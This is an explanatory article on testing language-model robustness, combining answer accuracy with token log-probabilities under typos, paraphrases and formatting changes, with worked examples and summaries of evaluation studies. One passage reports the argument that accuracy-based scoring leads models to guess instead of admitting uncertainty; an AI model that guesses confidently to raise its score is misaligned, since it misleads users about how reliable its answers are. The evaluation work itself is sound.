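# Measuring a language model's robustness with answer correctness and token log-probabilities together

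## What the two measures record

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, or token, and writes an answer by producing likely tokens one at a time. Testers usually ask the model questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. To measure robustness, they then alter the questions in ways that should not matter, such as adding a typo or swapping in a synonym, and count again. A fuller test records both whether each answer is right and how much probability the model gave it, before and after the changes. The two measures often conflict, and some failures appear in only one of them.

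### From logits to log-probabilities

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

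One example is the question "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?", where the right answer is Yes. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the vocabulary holds only Yes and No, with logits of 3 and 1 respectively.

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+e^{1}} = \frac{20.086}{22.804} = 0.88 \qquad P(\text{No}) = \frac{e^{1}}{e^{3}+e^{1}} = \frac{2.718}{22.804} = 0.12$$

With greedy decoding, which returns the most probable token, the model answers Yes. The method is the same for more tokens. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with four candidate words to follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

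Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, as Calvin University's *Logits and Perplexity in Causal Language Models* points out. Adding 10 to both scores in the Danube example leaves the probabilities at 0.88 and 0.12, because the scores still differ by 2.

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability, which is −0.13 for Yes and −2.13 for No. Zero means certainty, and more negative numbers mean less probable tokens. Software works with logarithms because the probability of a long answer is a product of many small numbers, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. Raising *e* to the log-probability gives the probability again. OpenAI's developer guide *Using logprobs* (2023) does this conversion for a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra. When asked to choose a news category for the headline, the model gave "Art" a log-probability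 of −0.028 (97.23%) and "Sports" −4.278 (1.39%).

The probabilities also depend on temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. At temperature 2 the Danube logits shrink to 1.5 and 0.5, and Yes gets a probability of 0.73. At temperature 0.5 they grow to 6 and 2, and Yes gets 0.98. Yes is the most probable answer each time. An answer's probability can therefore change a lot while the answer stays the same, which is one reason to record the two separately.

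### The terms

Suppose the tester writes "Is the Danbue longer than the Rhine?" and the logits for Yes and No are 2 and 1.5. A rougher version, "Is teh Danbue lnoger tahn the Rhine?", gives 1 and 2. The probability of Yes falls from 0.88 to 0.62 with the first version and to 0.27 with the second. These numbers are invented to illustrate the terms.

| Term | Meaning | In the Danube example |
|---|---|---|
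| Perturbation | A deliberate change to the input text, usually meant to leave the correct answer unchanged | "Danbue" for "Danube" |
| Clean input, perturbed input | The original text and its altered version | The first question; either misspelled one |
| Correctness | Whether one answer is right | Right, right, wrong |
| Accuracy | The share of answers that are right | Two out of three |
| Confidence | The probability the model gave to the answer it returned, right or wrong | 0.88, 0.62, 0.73 |
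| Correct-answer probability | The probability the model gave to the right answer, whether or not it returned it | 0.88, 0.62, 0.27 |
| Margin | The gap between two competing answers, in logits or in probability | Yes minus No, in logits: 2, 0.5, −1 |
| Calibration | Agreement between confidence and accuracy | Of 100 answers given at 0.88, about 88 are right |
| Robustness | How well a model keeps its correct behaviour when the input changes in ways that should not matter | Yes survives one typo and not four |

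Confidence and correct-answer probability are easy to confuse because they are equal whenever the model's answer is right. They differ when the answer is wrong, as it is in the third version of the question. Between the second and third versions, correct-answer probability falls from 0.62 to 0.27 but confidence rises from 0.62 to 0.73, so a plot of confidence alone would look like a recovery.

A margin is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is measured in log-odds or probability. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) illustrates this for models that return probabilities over a fixed set of answers instead of text. Removing one supporting cue from an input might cut an answer's log-odds (the same as the logit margin when there are two answers) from 4.5 to 2.8, while its probability would fall only from 0.989 to 0.943. The softmax flattens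 near a probability of 1, so a large loss of support can lower the probability only slightly.

It also matters which two answers the margin compares. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, another developer guide, takes the gap between the two highest log-probabilities and flags the item as ambiguous if the gap is small. That gap can never be negative, even when the top answer is wrong. In the third Danube question, for example, the wrong answer leads by 1 in logits, which looks like a comfortable margin.

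Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer, and it doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a confidence score fixed at 0.5 for answers that were right half the time. Its calibration error was zero, but it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

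A more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026), models predicted how readers of a Luxembourgish news site would rate comments. Moving from a 3-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one raised accuracy but worsened calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 leading models to state their confidence in words and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

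Definitions of robustness vary. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) defines it as the relative insensitivity of answers to variants with the same meaning. By that definition, a model that answers No to all three Danube questions is perfectly robust. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021) instead requires performance to hold up, and degrade gracefully, as inputs drift from the training data. The definition in the table is closer to the second, since it treats only correct behaviour as worth preserving.

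### Right or wrong, confident or unsure

A confidence threshold, such as 0.8, separates confident answers from the rest. Combining this split with correctness gives four categories, which mean quite different things to a person relying on the answer.

| | Confident | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The person acts on the answer, and it works out. | The person checks an answer that was fine. The cost is time. |
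| Wrong | The person acts on the answer with no warning that anything is amiss. | The low confidence prompts a check, which can catch the error. |

A model can give a wrong answer with high certainty (the bottom-left cell) even when it can answer the question correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) picked factual questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked plainly, then put the same questions inside natural-sounding prompts and collected the answers that turned wrong. Between 9% and 43% of those wrong answers were high-certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. The researchers set the certainty threshold where it best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each, because that made confident errors harder to find. Many correct answers also fell below the threshold (the top-right cell).

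Ordinary prompts can produce wrong answers with high probability. In one prompt from *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, a child asks for help with a school project. With that opening, about a fifth of the wrong answers from the base version of Mistral, a small open model, had a probability of 0.5 or more. In the version with extra training to follow instructions, about a fifth had a probability of 0.9 or more. The models in both papers have between 7 and 27 billion parameters and date from 2024, so the percentages may well not carry over to current systems. The more general finding, that some wrong answers have high probability, seems safer.

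### Why accuracy alone fell short

Early robustness tests did not cover these cells. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) is a careful example of the older approach. Moradi and Samwald fine-tuned four language models on five tasks, then altered the test texts by character (inserted, deleted or swapped letters, common misspellings) and by word (repetitions, synonyms, changed tense). On film-review sentiment, the score of one model, RoBERTa, fell from 94.0 to 64.0 when common misspellings replaced the correct words. Averaged over all the character-level changes, RoBERTa lost 18.4 points with one edit per text and 21.9 with up to four, so most of the loss came with the first edit. Twenty volunteers judged 94% of the milder perturbed texts understandable and unchanged in meaning, so the lower scores were not due to unreadable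 texts or changed meanings.

Newer models have the same weakness in a milder form. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), typos in 5% of the words lowered GPT-5-thinking-nano's score from 91.26% to 86.45%, and that of the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B from 66.7% to 51.01%. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and spacing changes lowered scores by several points even in the largest models it tested. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as badly as models with downloadable weights.

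These results are all drops in a score, which don't show how confident a model was in its wrong answers. RoBERTa lost 30 points to misspellings, but Moradi and Samwald recorded only task scores, so we can't tell whether it gave the new wrong answers a probability of 0.55 or 0.99. A simple threshold would have sent most of them to a human reader at 0.55 but accepted them at 0.99. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the general point with two models that are each right 90% of the time. If only one model's confidence tracks its correctness, users can use confidence to spot that model's likely errors but not the other's. They checked public reports for nine recent model families and found no calibration figures in any of them.

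Scoring by accuracy also affects how models behave. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most scoring rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty, so developers who optimise for the score end up with models that guess.

Accuracy also misses changes in probability that don't flip the answer. The single typo in the Danube question lowered the probability of the right answer by 26 points but left accuracy unchanged. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) report a real case in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, where they removed accents from a French arithmetic question in two stages. Qwen3-14B kept the right answer at the first stage and lost it at the second, but the probability of the right answer had shifted before the flip.

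Yu and colleagues tested six models on 3,360 questions, each in an original and two altered versions. The heavier alterations lowered the models' accuracy by only 0.63 to 1.79 points. Qwen3-32B lost 0.68 points and Qwen3-14B lost 1.31, so the larger model looks more robust by accuracy. But the average negative log-probability of the correct answer, where higher is worse, rose by 0.023 for the 32B model and 0.018 for the 14B, which favors the smaller one. These differences are too small to rank the two models with confidence, but testing accuracy alone would not have shown that the measures disagree. Of the eight earlier benchmarks and robustness tests that Yu and colleagues list for comparison, one scored probabilities.

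### Why confidence alone will not do

Measuring confidence does not require an answer key, so a tester can compute it on any text, including unlabelled live traffic, and track how it changes when the wording changes. Xia and colleagues propose measures of this kind, which check whether confidence stays steady across rewordings.

Without an answer key, log-probabilities can't be used to tell a confident error from a confident correct answer. OpenAI's guide contains an example in which the model had to decide whether a short article on Ada Lovelace held enough information to answer a question about the concepts she developed with Charles Babbage. The guide lists that question among those the article only partly covers, but the model classified the article as sufficient with 99.59% confidence. OpenAI concludes that confidence measures certainty in a classification, not whether the classification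 is correct.

Measuring a score's stability can't replace checking answers against an answer key. In the simulation by Xia and colleagues, the score fixed at 0.5 also received a perfect stability rating because it never changed.

Log-probabilities still carry some information about correctness. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) found that individual token probabilities in answers to mathematics problems were often close to the maximum, but that the probabilities pooled over a whole answer differed slightly and consistently between right and wrong solutions. They could establish this difference only because they knew which solutions were right.

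### The order of an evaluation

A test that keeps both records runs in five steps.

1. Choose the changes. The tester picks alterations that should leave the right answer as it was, checks that they do, and fixes a scale for their size before seeing any results.
2. Compute confidence. This means deciding which tokens count as the answer and converting their log-probabilities in the same way for clean and perturbed inputs. Correct-answer probability goes into the record too.
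3. Run the pairs. The model gets each item clean and perturbed under identical settings, and the two results stay linked. If 8 answers in 100 go from right to wrong (harmful flips) and 5 go from wrong to right (corrections), accuracy falls by only 3 points although 13 answers changed sides.
4. Interpret. The main question is whether confidence fell on the items where correctness did. The tester also has to rule out duller explanations such as answer bias, a tendency to favour one answer, "No" for instance, whatever the item says.
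5. Report both measures for both conditions, along with the type and size of the changes, the number of items and the uncertainty in each figure.

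## Choosing the perturbations and measuring their size

How badly a perturbation garbles a question is a poor guide to whether it changes the correct answer. A question with four typos can still be answerable, while a single substitution that reads naturally can reverse the answer.

### Kinds of change

| Kind | Example | What it disturbs | What it should leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | "Danbue" for "Danube" | Spelling, and with it the tokens | Numbers, formulas and the reader's ability to recognise each word |
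| Words | "lengthier" for "longer" | Vocabulary | Technical terms and the sense of the sentence |
| Sentence structure | "The idea was proposed by Maslow" for "Maslow proposed the idea" | Word order and grammar | The content words, and who did what |
| Paraphrase | "Does the Danube exceed the Rhine in length?" | Vocabulary and grammar together | The question and its difficulty |
| Formatting | Doubled spaces, or quotation marks around the question | Layout | Every word |
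| Irrelevant text | "I live in Vienna. Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" | How much of the prompt bears on the question | The question itself, with no new hint about the answer |

*Brittlebench* has the widest set of recent measurements, with 15 changes on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The next table shows how many accuracy points four of its eight models lost under nine of those changes. A negative number is a gain.

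| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.28 | 9.32 | 7.49 | 9.32 |
| Function words deleted ("of", "the") | 4.56 | 8.34 | 6.99 | 6.15 |
| Runs of spaces inserted | 6.49 | 4.50 | 5.49 | 9.42 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.19 | 3.68 | −0.05 | 1.10 |
| Paraphrase, new vocabulary | 0.08 | 4.83 | 0.83 | −2.73 |
| Paraphrase, new grammar | 0.38 | 5.66 | 0.88 | −1.78 |
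| Five quotation marks at each end | 1.87 | 0.77 | 6.65 | 21.61 |
| Persona added | 0.96 | 4.01 | 1.04 | 14.78 |
| Emotional phrase added | 0.59 | 4.07 | 1.37 | 2.53 |

The order of the changes, from most to least harmful, differs in all four columns, so testing one kind of change gives little information about the others. The paper's headline loss of about 21 points matches only one cell, for quotation marks on Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5's results also look odd because it lost between 3.5 and 5.7 points under almost every mild change, including spaces around punctuation, which barely affected the other three models. The researchers ran each condition once, with GPT-5 in minimal reasoning mode, so part of that loss may come from something other than the edits.

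In *Brittlebench*, typos lowered the scores of all eight models by between 4.28 and 9.32 points. Tran (2026) reports smaller losses in *perturber*, which describes a software library of 68 ready-made changes and gives early results from an unfinished study on ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions. Realistic typos lowered scores by 2.30 points on average, stretched letters ("Which isss aaaa renewable resource?") by 1.88, confusable words ("off" for "of") by 0.85 and doubled spaces by 0.34. The gap between the two typo results is not surprising, since the default in *Brittlebench* gives every word a 50% chance of a typo, while Tran imitated the mistakes people make when typing and left the answer options unchanged. The models and benchmarks also differ. Tran points out that two studies can both report a figure for "typos" and mean different edits.

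*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) separates vocabulary from grammar by rewriting three benchmarks in two ways. One version replaced words with synonyms, and the other rearranged sentences but kept the words, for instance by turning active into passive. Across 23 models, synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 7.72 points on average, and rearrangement lowered it by 1.64. The gap was narrower on SQuAD, where the model finds the answer in a passage (3.38 points against 2.72), and on a set of clinical cases (1.25 against 0.54, out of 50).

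Some of the 7.72 points probably reflect questions that the rewriting damaged. Llama 3.3 70B lost 9.3 points to synonyms on MMLU, but only 0.83 to the vocabulary paraphrases in *Brittlebench*. The two studies used different benchmarks and also changed different parts of the text. In *Brittlebench*, GPT-4o paraphrased the question, whereas Kostić and colleagues rewrote whole items, including the answer options. In their example, the right answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", even though their prompt told the rewriting model to preserve domain terminology. A student who knows the theory by its name could easily miss that option. The rearranged version of the same item leaves all four options unchanged.

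In that study, Gemma 3 270M scored 13.3% on the clean MMLU questions and lost no accuracy when words were replaced with synonyms, while GPT-OSS-120b scored 86.1% and lost 9.7 points. A small drop is informative only if the clean score is well above chance, because perturbing the questions won't make a model that is already guessing less accurate.

Formatting changes can lower a model's score a lot even though they leave every word in place. Adding quotation marks at each end of the prompt lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 16.47 points, while adding the same number of spaces didn't lower it. Claude Opus 4.5 scored slightly higher with padding of spaces or line breaks.

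Irrelevant text is the hardest kind of perturbation to keep neutral. Kostić and colleagues cite earlier work in which unrelated sentences lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems and irrelevant patient details misled models on medical questions. The nearest equivalents in *Brittlebench* are the personas and emotional phrases, and their effects vary widely. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, such additions raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 53.75% to 65.58%. A persona may work as an instruction about how to answer, which would make it relevant, so a plain unrelated fact is a cleaner test.

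Testers sometimes combine several changes. On MMLU, some pairs lowered Qwen3 8B's score by up to about 45 points, far more than either change alone, and the result depended on the order. In Tran's example, capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", but merging first leaves only one word to capitalise. The record should therefore list the changes in order.

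### Measures of size

The simplest measure of a perturbation's size is the share of characters or words that the tester altered. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the clean text makes long and short items comparable. The change in token count is the number of tokens after the edit minus the number before. Token-edit distance is edit distance computed on tokens instead of characters, so it also includes replacements that leave the token count unchanged.

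Embedding distance is meant to measure how much a perturbation changes a text's meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. The usual distance between a clean text's vector *u* and a perturbed text's vector *v* is one minus the cosine of the angle between them.

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

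The toy vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.96, and so a cosine distance of 0.04. *Brittlebench* reports a similar mean cosine similarity, 0.962, between clean and perturbed texts, excluding paraphrases.

The other measures are easy to compute by hand. "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" has 36 characters and seven words. We assume it has eight tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark. We also assume that the tokenizer splits the misspellings into t·eh, Dan·bue, l·n·oger and t·ahn, and uses one token for each additional space. Real tokenizers may split them differently.

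| Altered question | Character edits | Words altered or added | Tokens | Token edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is teh Danbue lnoger tahn the Rhine? | 8 (22%) | 4 (57%) | 13 | 9 |
| The clean question with all six spaces doubled | 6 (17%) | 0 | 14 | 6 |
| Is the river Danube longer than the river Rhine? | 12 (33%) | 2 (29%) | 10 | 2 |
| Is the Danube shorter than the Rhine? | 4 (11%) | 1 (14%) | 8 | 1 |

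Which edit is largest depends on the measure. Adding "river" twice is the largest change by character edits, the typos are the largest by words altered and by token edits, and the doubled spaces are the largest by token count. A popular variant of edit distance counts a swap of neighbouring letters as a single edit, which lowers the typos' distance from 8 to 4 and puts them below the doubled spaces. The edit in the last row has the lowest figure in three of the four columns, but it is the only one that changes the right answer from Yes to No.

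Real items show a similar mismatch between a perturbation's size and the harm it does. In one of Tran's examples, doubled spaces raised a question's token count from 7 to 9, and the model's answer changed from right to wrong. In another, a confusable word left the count at 20, and the answer also changed from right to wrong.

Tran measures perturbations using edit distance together with a language model that judges whether two texts mean the same. Embedding distance ought to ignore harmless edits, but Tran argues that it would mostly repeat what the judge already shows. Cosine similarity between embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the judge's verdicts, while edit distance was less closely related to them (−0.37). The comparison used only six source texts, so the exact correlations are weak evidence, but it is sensible anyway to record one measure of surface change and one of meaning.

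The size of a perturbation is most useful for comparing changes of the same kind. In *Brittlebench*, accuracy in two large models fell fairly steadily as the number of typos per prompt rose. More spaces or line breaks made little difference, while more quotation marks caused sharp drops. A shared scale would treat ten typos and ten line breaks as equal. Look-alike characters, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a", fit a common scale even less well, because a reader sees no change. Any correlation between size and performance depends on how size is measured, so the tester has to choose the measure before seeing the results.

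### How tokenization shapes the response

A model receives text as tokens, so a small edit to the text can be a large edit to the model's input. The most direct evidence comes from *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026), which compared random character substitutions with word deletions. Deleting a word only removes its tokens, but substituting one character makes the tokenizer split the whole word again, often into unrelated fragments. Across five tokenizer families, one character substitution changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while one word deletion changed 1.0 to 1.7.

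The gap between character edits and word deletions is much wider at equal rates. Altering 10% of characters produced a token-edit distance 6 to 10 times as large as deleting 10% of words. This is partly because a sentence has several times as many characters as words, so altering 10% of them takes many more edits. A noise rate of 10% therefore specifies the size of a perturbation only if the tester also states whether it applies to characters or words.

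Tao and colleagues then measured how far each type of noise shifted the next-token probabilities of 18 language models. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and about 0.69 when they do not overlap. The models responded almost alike to word deletion. The standard deviation across their curves averaged 2.0% of the mean, compared with 4.8% for character noise.

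The evidence that tokenizers cause the spread comes mainly from embedding models, where the effect is bigger. Nine of them differed by 14.2% under character noise, but models that shared a tokenizer differed by only 5.6% in one group and 8.6% in another. The researchers also used the same training for three ordinary models and one that reads single characters, which has no multi-character tokens for noise to break up. With 10% of characters altered, the character-level model kept 70% of its clean score on a sentence-similarity test, while the others kept between 49% and 55%.

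This is good evidence that the tokenizer matters, but it doesn't explain everything. When a word edit and a character edit changed the same number of tokens, the word edit still shifted the embedding about three times as far, presumably because removing a content word loses information that a misspelling mostly preserves. For language models, the study measured shifts in probability rather than accuracy, and it tested only open models of up to 72 billion parameters, all in English.

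A tester who compares models under typos should give them all the same altered text but count the tokens separately for each model, because the same typo can be a bigger disturbance for one than for another. With 10% of characters altered, the nine embedding models kept between 51% and 63% of their clean performance, so a typo's size as measured by embedding distance depends partly on which embedding model the tester uses.

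### Checking that the right answer has survived

The most convincing check is to give people the perturbed item without the clean one and see whether they reach the answer in the key. This is slow, so most studies only check whether the meaning has changed. For *Brittlebench*, three experts compared clean and perturbed versions for the four riskiest changes (typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words), with 35 items for each combination of benchmark and change. GPT-5 then judged 2,400 pairs by the same rules and found five in which the edit had damaged something essential. One type of failure came from splitting a phrase like "greater than", and another came from deleting an "of" or "to" that linked two quantities.

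Five failures in 2,400 is reassuring, but the experts and GPT-5 could both see the clean text, which makes a garbled sentence easier to understand. A stricter test would have people solve a sample of the perturbed items without seeing the originals.

Automatic judges make mistakes. Tran's judge, Llama 3.3 70B, accepted every formatting and padding change and 74% of word-level changes, but only 15% of edits that deliberately altered the content. However, it also accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which seems unlikely to have the same answer. A person should read some of the approved items as well as the rejected ones.

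Preventing damage is easier than finding it afterwards. The program that makes the edits can skip numbers, units, formulas, names, technical terms, negations and words of comparison. Answer options usually belong on the list too, as does code. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.20% to 0.92%, largely because the model copied the broken spacing into its program, writing, for example, "numbe r". The intended logic often survived but the program could not run, so the score mostly reflects this copying.

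Numbers are the clearest example of text that a perturbation should leave unchanged, since a swap that turns 48 into 84 gives a mathematics problem a new answer. In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2027) tested LLaDA-8B on GSM8K. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion model, which fills in a hidden answer over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Its accuracy was 0.37 when they swapped neighbouring characters, including digits, and 0.765 when they used real misspellings from a Wikipedia list that contains no numerals. The misspellings altered 15.9% of the words but left the numbers intact in all 400 problems, while the swaps left them intact in only 46%.

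Yadav and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the surviving numbers. That is plausible, but their data don't establish it. LLaDA scored only 0.560 on the clean problems, and misspelling a problem shouldn't make it 20 points easier, so something else probably differed between the runs. The researchers also had a second model, LLaMA 3 8B, pick out the swapped-character problems whose numbers and question were still recoverable. If damaged numbers were the main cause, accuracy should have been higher on those, but it was 0.333, slightly below the 0.372 for the full set. LLaMA 3 8B barely agreed with a direct check of the numerals, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation either. Protecting numbers makes sense whatever explains the gap, because the answer key depends on them.

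### Edits that should change the answer

A model can also be too stable. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) edited 50 programming problems from the coding practice site LeetCode and gave them to six mid-2025 frontier models. One edit reversed the task by swapping a decisive word, such as "max" for "min". The models reacted to this edit in only 54% of cases, and versions with extra training in reasoning reacted less often than their base models.

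Another edit deleted words from the problem text in steps of 10%. With 90% of the prompt gone, the models still produced a correct solution 85% of the time. A tenth of the description is too little to work out an unfamiliar task, so the models most likely recognised well-known problems from what was left. Ismailov and Asanova found that hiding conspicuous clues, such as the name of the function, could force a model to reconsider. Solvability checks therefore shouldn't rely on a model's continued success, which doesn't prove that the text still contains the question.

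A perturbation set should therefore include some edits that change the answer, each with its own entry in the answer key. In the Danube question, replacing "longer" with "shorter" does this. A model that answers Yes to both versions would look stable in a test that used only edits that keep the answer the same. The tester should score the answer-changing items separately, because an unchanged answer is wrong for them. Problems written for the test are better than famous ones, because a model can't answer them from memory.

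## Computing confidence from log-probabilities

A model returns a log-probability for each token in its answer, and often for a few alternatives to that token. A tester has to combine these into one confidence score per answer. The usual formulas give different scores for the same answer, so the tester should choose a formula before seeing any results.

### Answers of one token

The earlier Danube example assumed a vocabulary of two words. A real model can also start its reply with another word, such as "The" in "The Danube is longer". Suppose it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, "No" 0.20 and "The" 0.20.

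The simplest measure is the probability of the token the model returned, converted from its log-probability.

$$p(\text{Yes}) = e^{-0.511} = 0.60$$

If only the listed options count as answers, the tester can renormalise, which means dividing by the total probability of the options.

$$p_{\text{options}}(\text{Yes}) = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})} = \frac{0.60}{0.60+0.20} = 0.75$$

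Renormalising hides the total probability the model assigned to the options. If a typo cut Yes to 0.06 and No to 0.02, because most of the probability had shifted to tokens that begin a question about which river the user meant, the renormalised figure for Yes would still be 0.75. The record should therefore also include the options' total probability, which fell from 0.80 to 0.08 in this example.

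Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens.

$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \ln p_i = -(0.60 \ln 0.60 + 0.20 \ln 0.20 + 0.20 \ln 0.20) = 0.95$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability. With 0.60 on Yes and 0.40 on No, the confidence would be the same but the entropy would be 0.67 nats. Computing entropy exactly requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, and a short list of alternatives leaves out the less likely tokens.

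### Answers of several tokens

Suppose a model answers "Where does the Danube end?" with "the Black Sea", written as three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.30 and 0.98. Each probability is conditional on the earlier tokens, so the log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole answer.

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) = -0.11 - 1.20 - 0.02 = -1.33$$

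Here *x* is the question, *y* is the answer and *L* is the number of tokens in the answer. Raising *e* to −1.33 gives 0.26. Longer answers nearly always have lower totals, so many testers average per token instead. To compute the geometric mean, they average the log-probabilities and convert the result to a probability.

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right) = e^{-1.33/3} = 0.64$$

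The arithmetic mean averages the probabilities themselves.

$$\frac{0.90 + 0.30 + 0.98}{3} = 0.73$$

The arithmetic mean is never lower than the geometric mean, and the gap widens as the token probabilities become more uneven. An answer with a probability of 0.73 on each of its three tokens would have the same arithmetic mean as "the Black Sea", but its overall probability would be 0.39 instead of 0.26. A good reason to avoid the arithmetic mean is that a single weak token hardly affects it, and here the weak token, "Black", is the one that names the sea.

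Some studies report perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean (1.56 here), so a higher perplexity means lower confidence.

| Quantity | Value in the examples | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the returned token | 0.60 | How likely was this one-token answer? |
| Renormalised probability | 0.75 | If the model picks one of the options, how likely is this one? |
| Entropy | 0.95 | How widely is the probability spread over the next token? |
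| Summed log-probability | −1.33 (0.26) | How likely was this exact wording from start to finish? |
| Geometric mean | 0.64 | How likely was a typical token of the answer? |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.73 | What was the plain average of the token probabilities? |

The tester can compute all of these except entropy for either the answer the model returned or the correct answer, and should store both. When the model is wrong, its confidence is a poor guide to the probability of the correct answer. If it picks a wrong option out of four with a confidence of 0.45, the correct option might have a probability of 0.44 or 0.01. A small rewording could easily make the model answer correctly in the first case but not in the second, and a tester who stored only the confidence can't tell the two cases apart.

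For a one-token answer, the probability of the correct answer is usually in the list of alternative tokens. For a longer answer, the tester appends the correct answer to the question, runs the model on the combined text, and reads the probability of each answer token.

### Comparing likelihoods across rewordings

*POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of scoring to measure sensitivity to wording without an answer key. The model answers *N* versions of a question, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, giving responses *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. The tester then computes how likely each response is under every other version.

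$$\psi = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j} \; \frac{\lvert \log P(y_j \mid x_i) - \log P(y_j \mid x_j) \rvert}{L_j}$$

The mean runs over all ordered pairs of different versions, and *L*ⱼ is the number of tokens in response *y*ⱼ. A model's POSIX score on a dataset is the average of ψ over the questions.

In the two-word version of the Danube example, the model answered Yes both times, with a probability of 0.88 on the clean question and 0.62 on the version with one typo. Both terms are |ln(0.88/0.62)|, so ψ is 0.35 even though the answer didn't change. The model answered No to the version with four typos. Comparing that version with the clean question gives terms of about 1.2 and 1.8, so ψ is 1.5. The calculation would be the same if the right answer were No.

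Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each question had 20 misspelled versions, 20 paraphrases and 20 versions in a different template, meaning the layout and labels around the question. On MMLU, Llama 2 7B scored 0.083 for misspellings, 0.160 for paraphrases and 1.12 for templates. Raising *e* to a score gives the typical factor by which a token's probability changed, which was 1.09 for misspellings and about 3 for templates. Templates had the largest effect in all eight models. On open-ended requests, paraphrases had the largest effect in six of the eight.

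The template scores may partly reflect layout. The models wrote five tokens per MMLU question although an answer letter needs only one, and a reply that copies the layout of one template will have a low probability under another. Adding one solved example to the prompt cut the template score of the base Mistral 7B from 1.22 to 0.20, which fits that explanation, but the instruction-tuned version's score fell only from 1.46 to 1.39. Larger models were not always less sensitive, since a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model was more sensitive on MMLU than the 1-billion-parameter version.

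POSIX doesn't account for correctness, and a rewording that makes the right answer more likely raises the score just as much as one that makes it less likely. Accuracy should therefore be reported beside it, unlike with scores that already include correctness. POSIX also takes a lot of computation, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of versions. With 21 versions, each question needs 420 comparisons.

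### Where the numbers mislead

A model can split its probability for one answer among several spellings. Suppose it gives "Yes" 0.30, "yes" 0.25 and "No" 0.40. Greedy decoding returns "No", although the two forms of "Yes" total 0.55. Perturbations make this worse, because typing the question in lower case may shift probability from "Yes" to "yes", which looks like a loss of confidence. An evaluator can avoid this by listing the accepted forms in advance and adding up their probabilities. This is easy for single tokens but much harder for phrases. As Chatterjee and colleagues point out, two responses can mean the same thing in different words and still have very different likelihoods.

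Sampling the answer causes a different problem, because the model with 0.60 on Yes and 0.20 on No will answer No about one time in five. If the clean run returns Yes and the perturbed run returns No, the result will look like a harmful flip with a fall in confidence from 0.60 to 0.20, even if the perturbation did not change the probabilities. Greedy decoding avoids this where the interface allows it.

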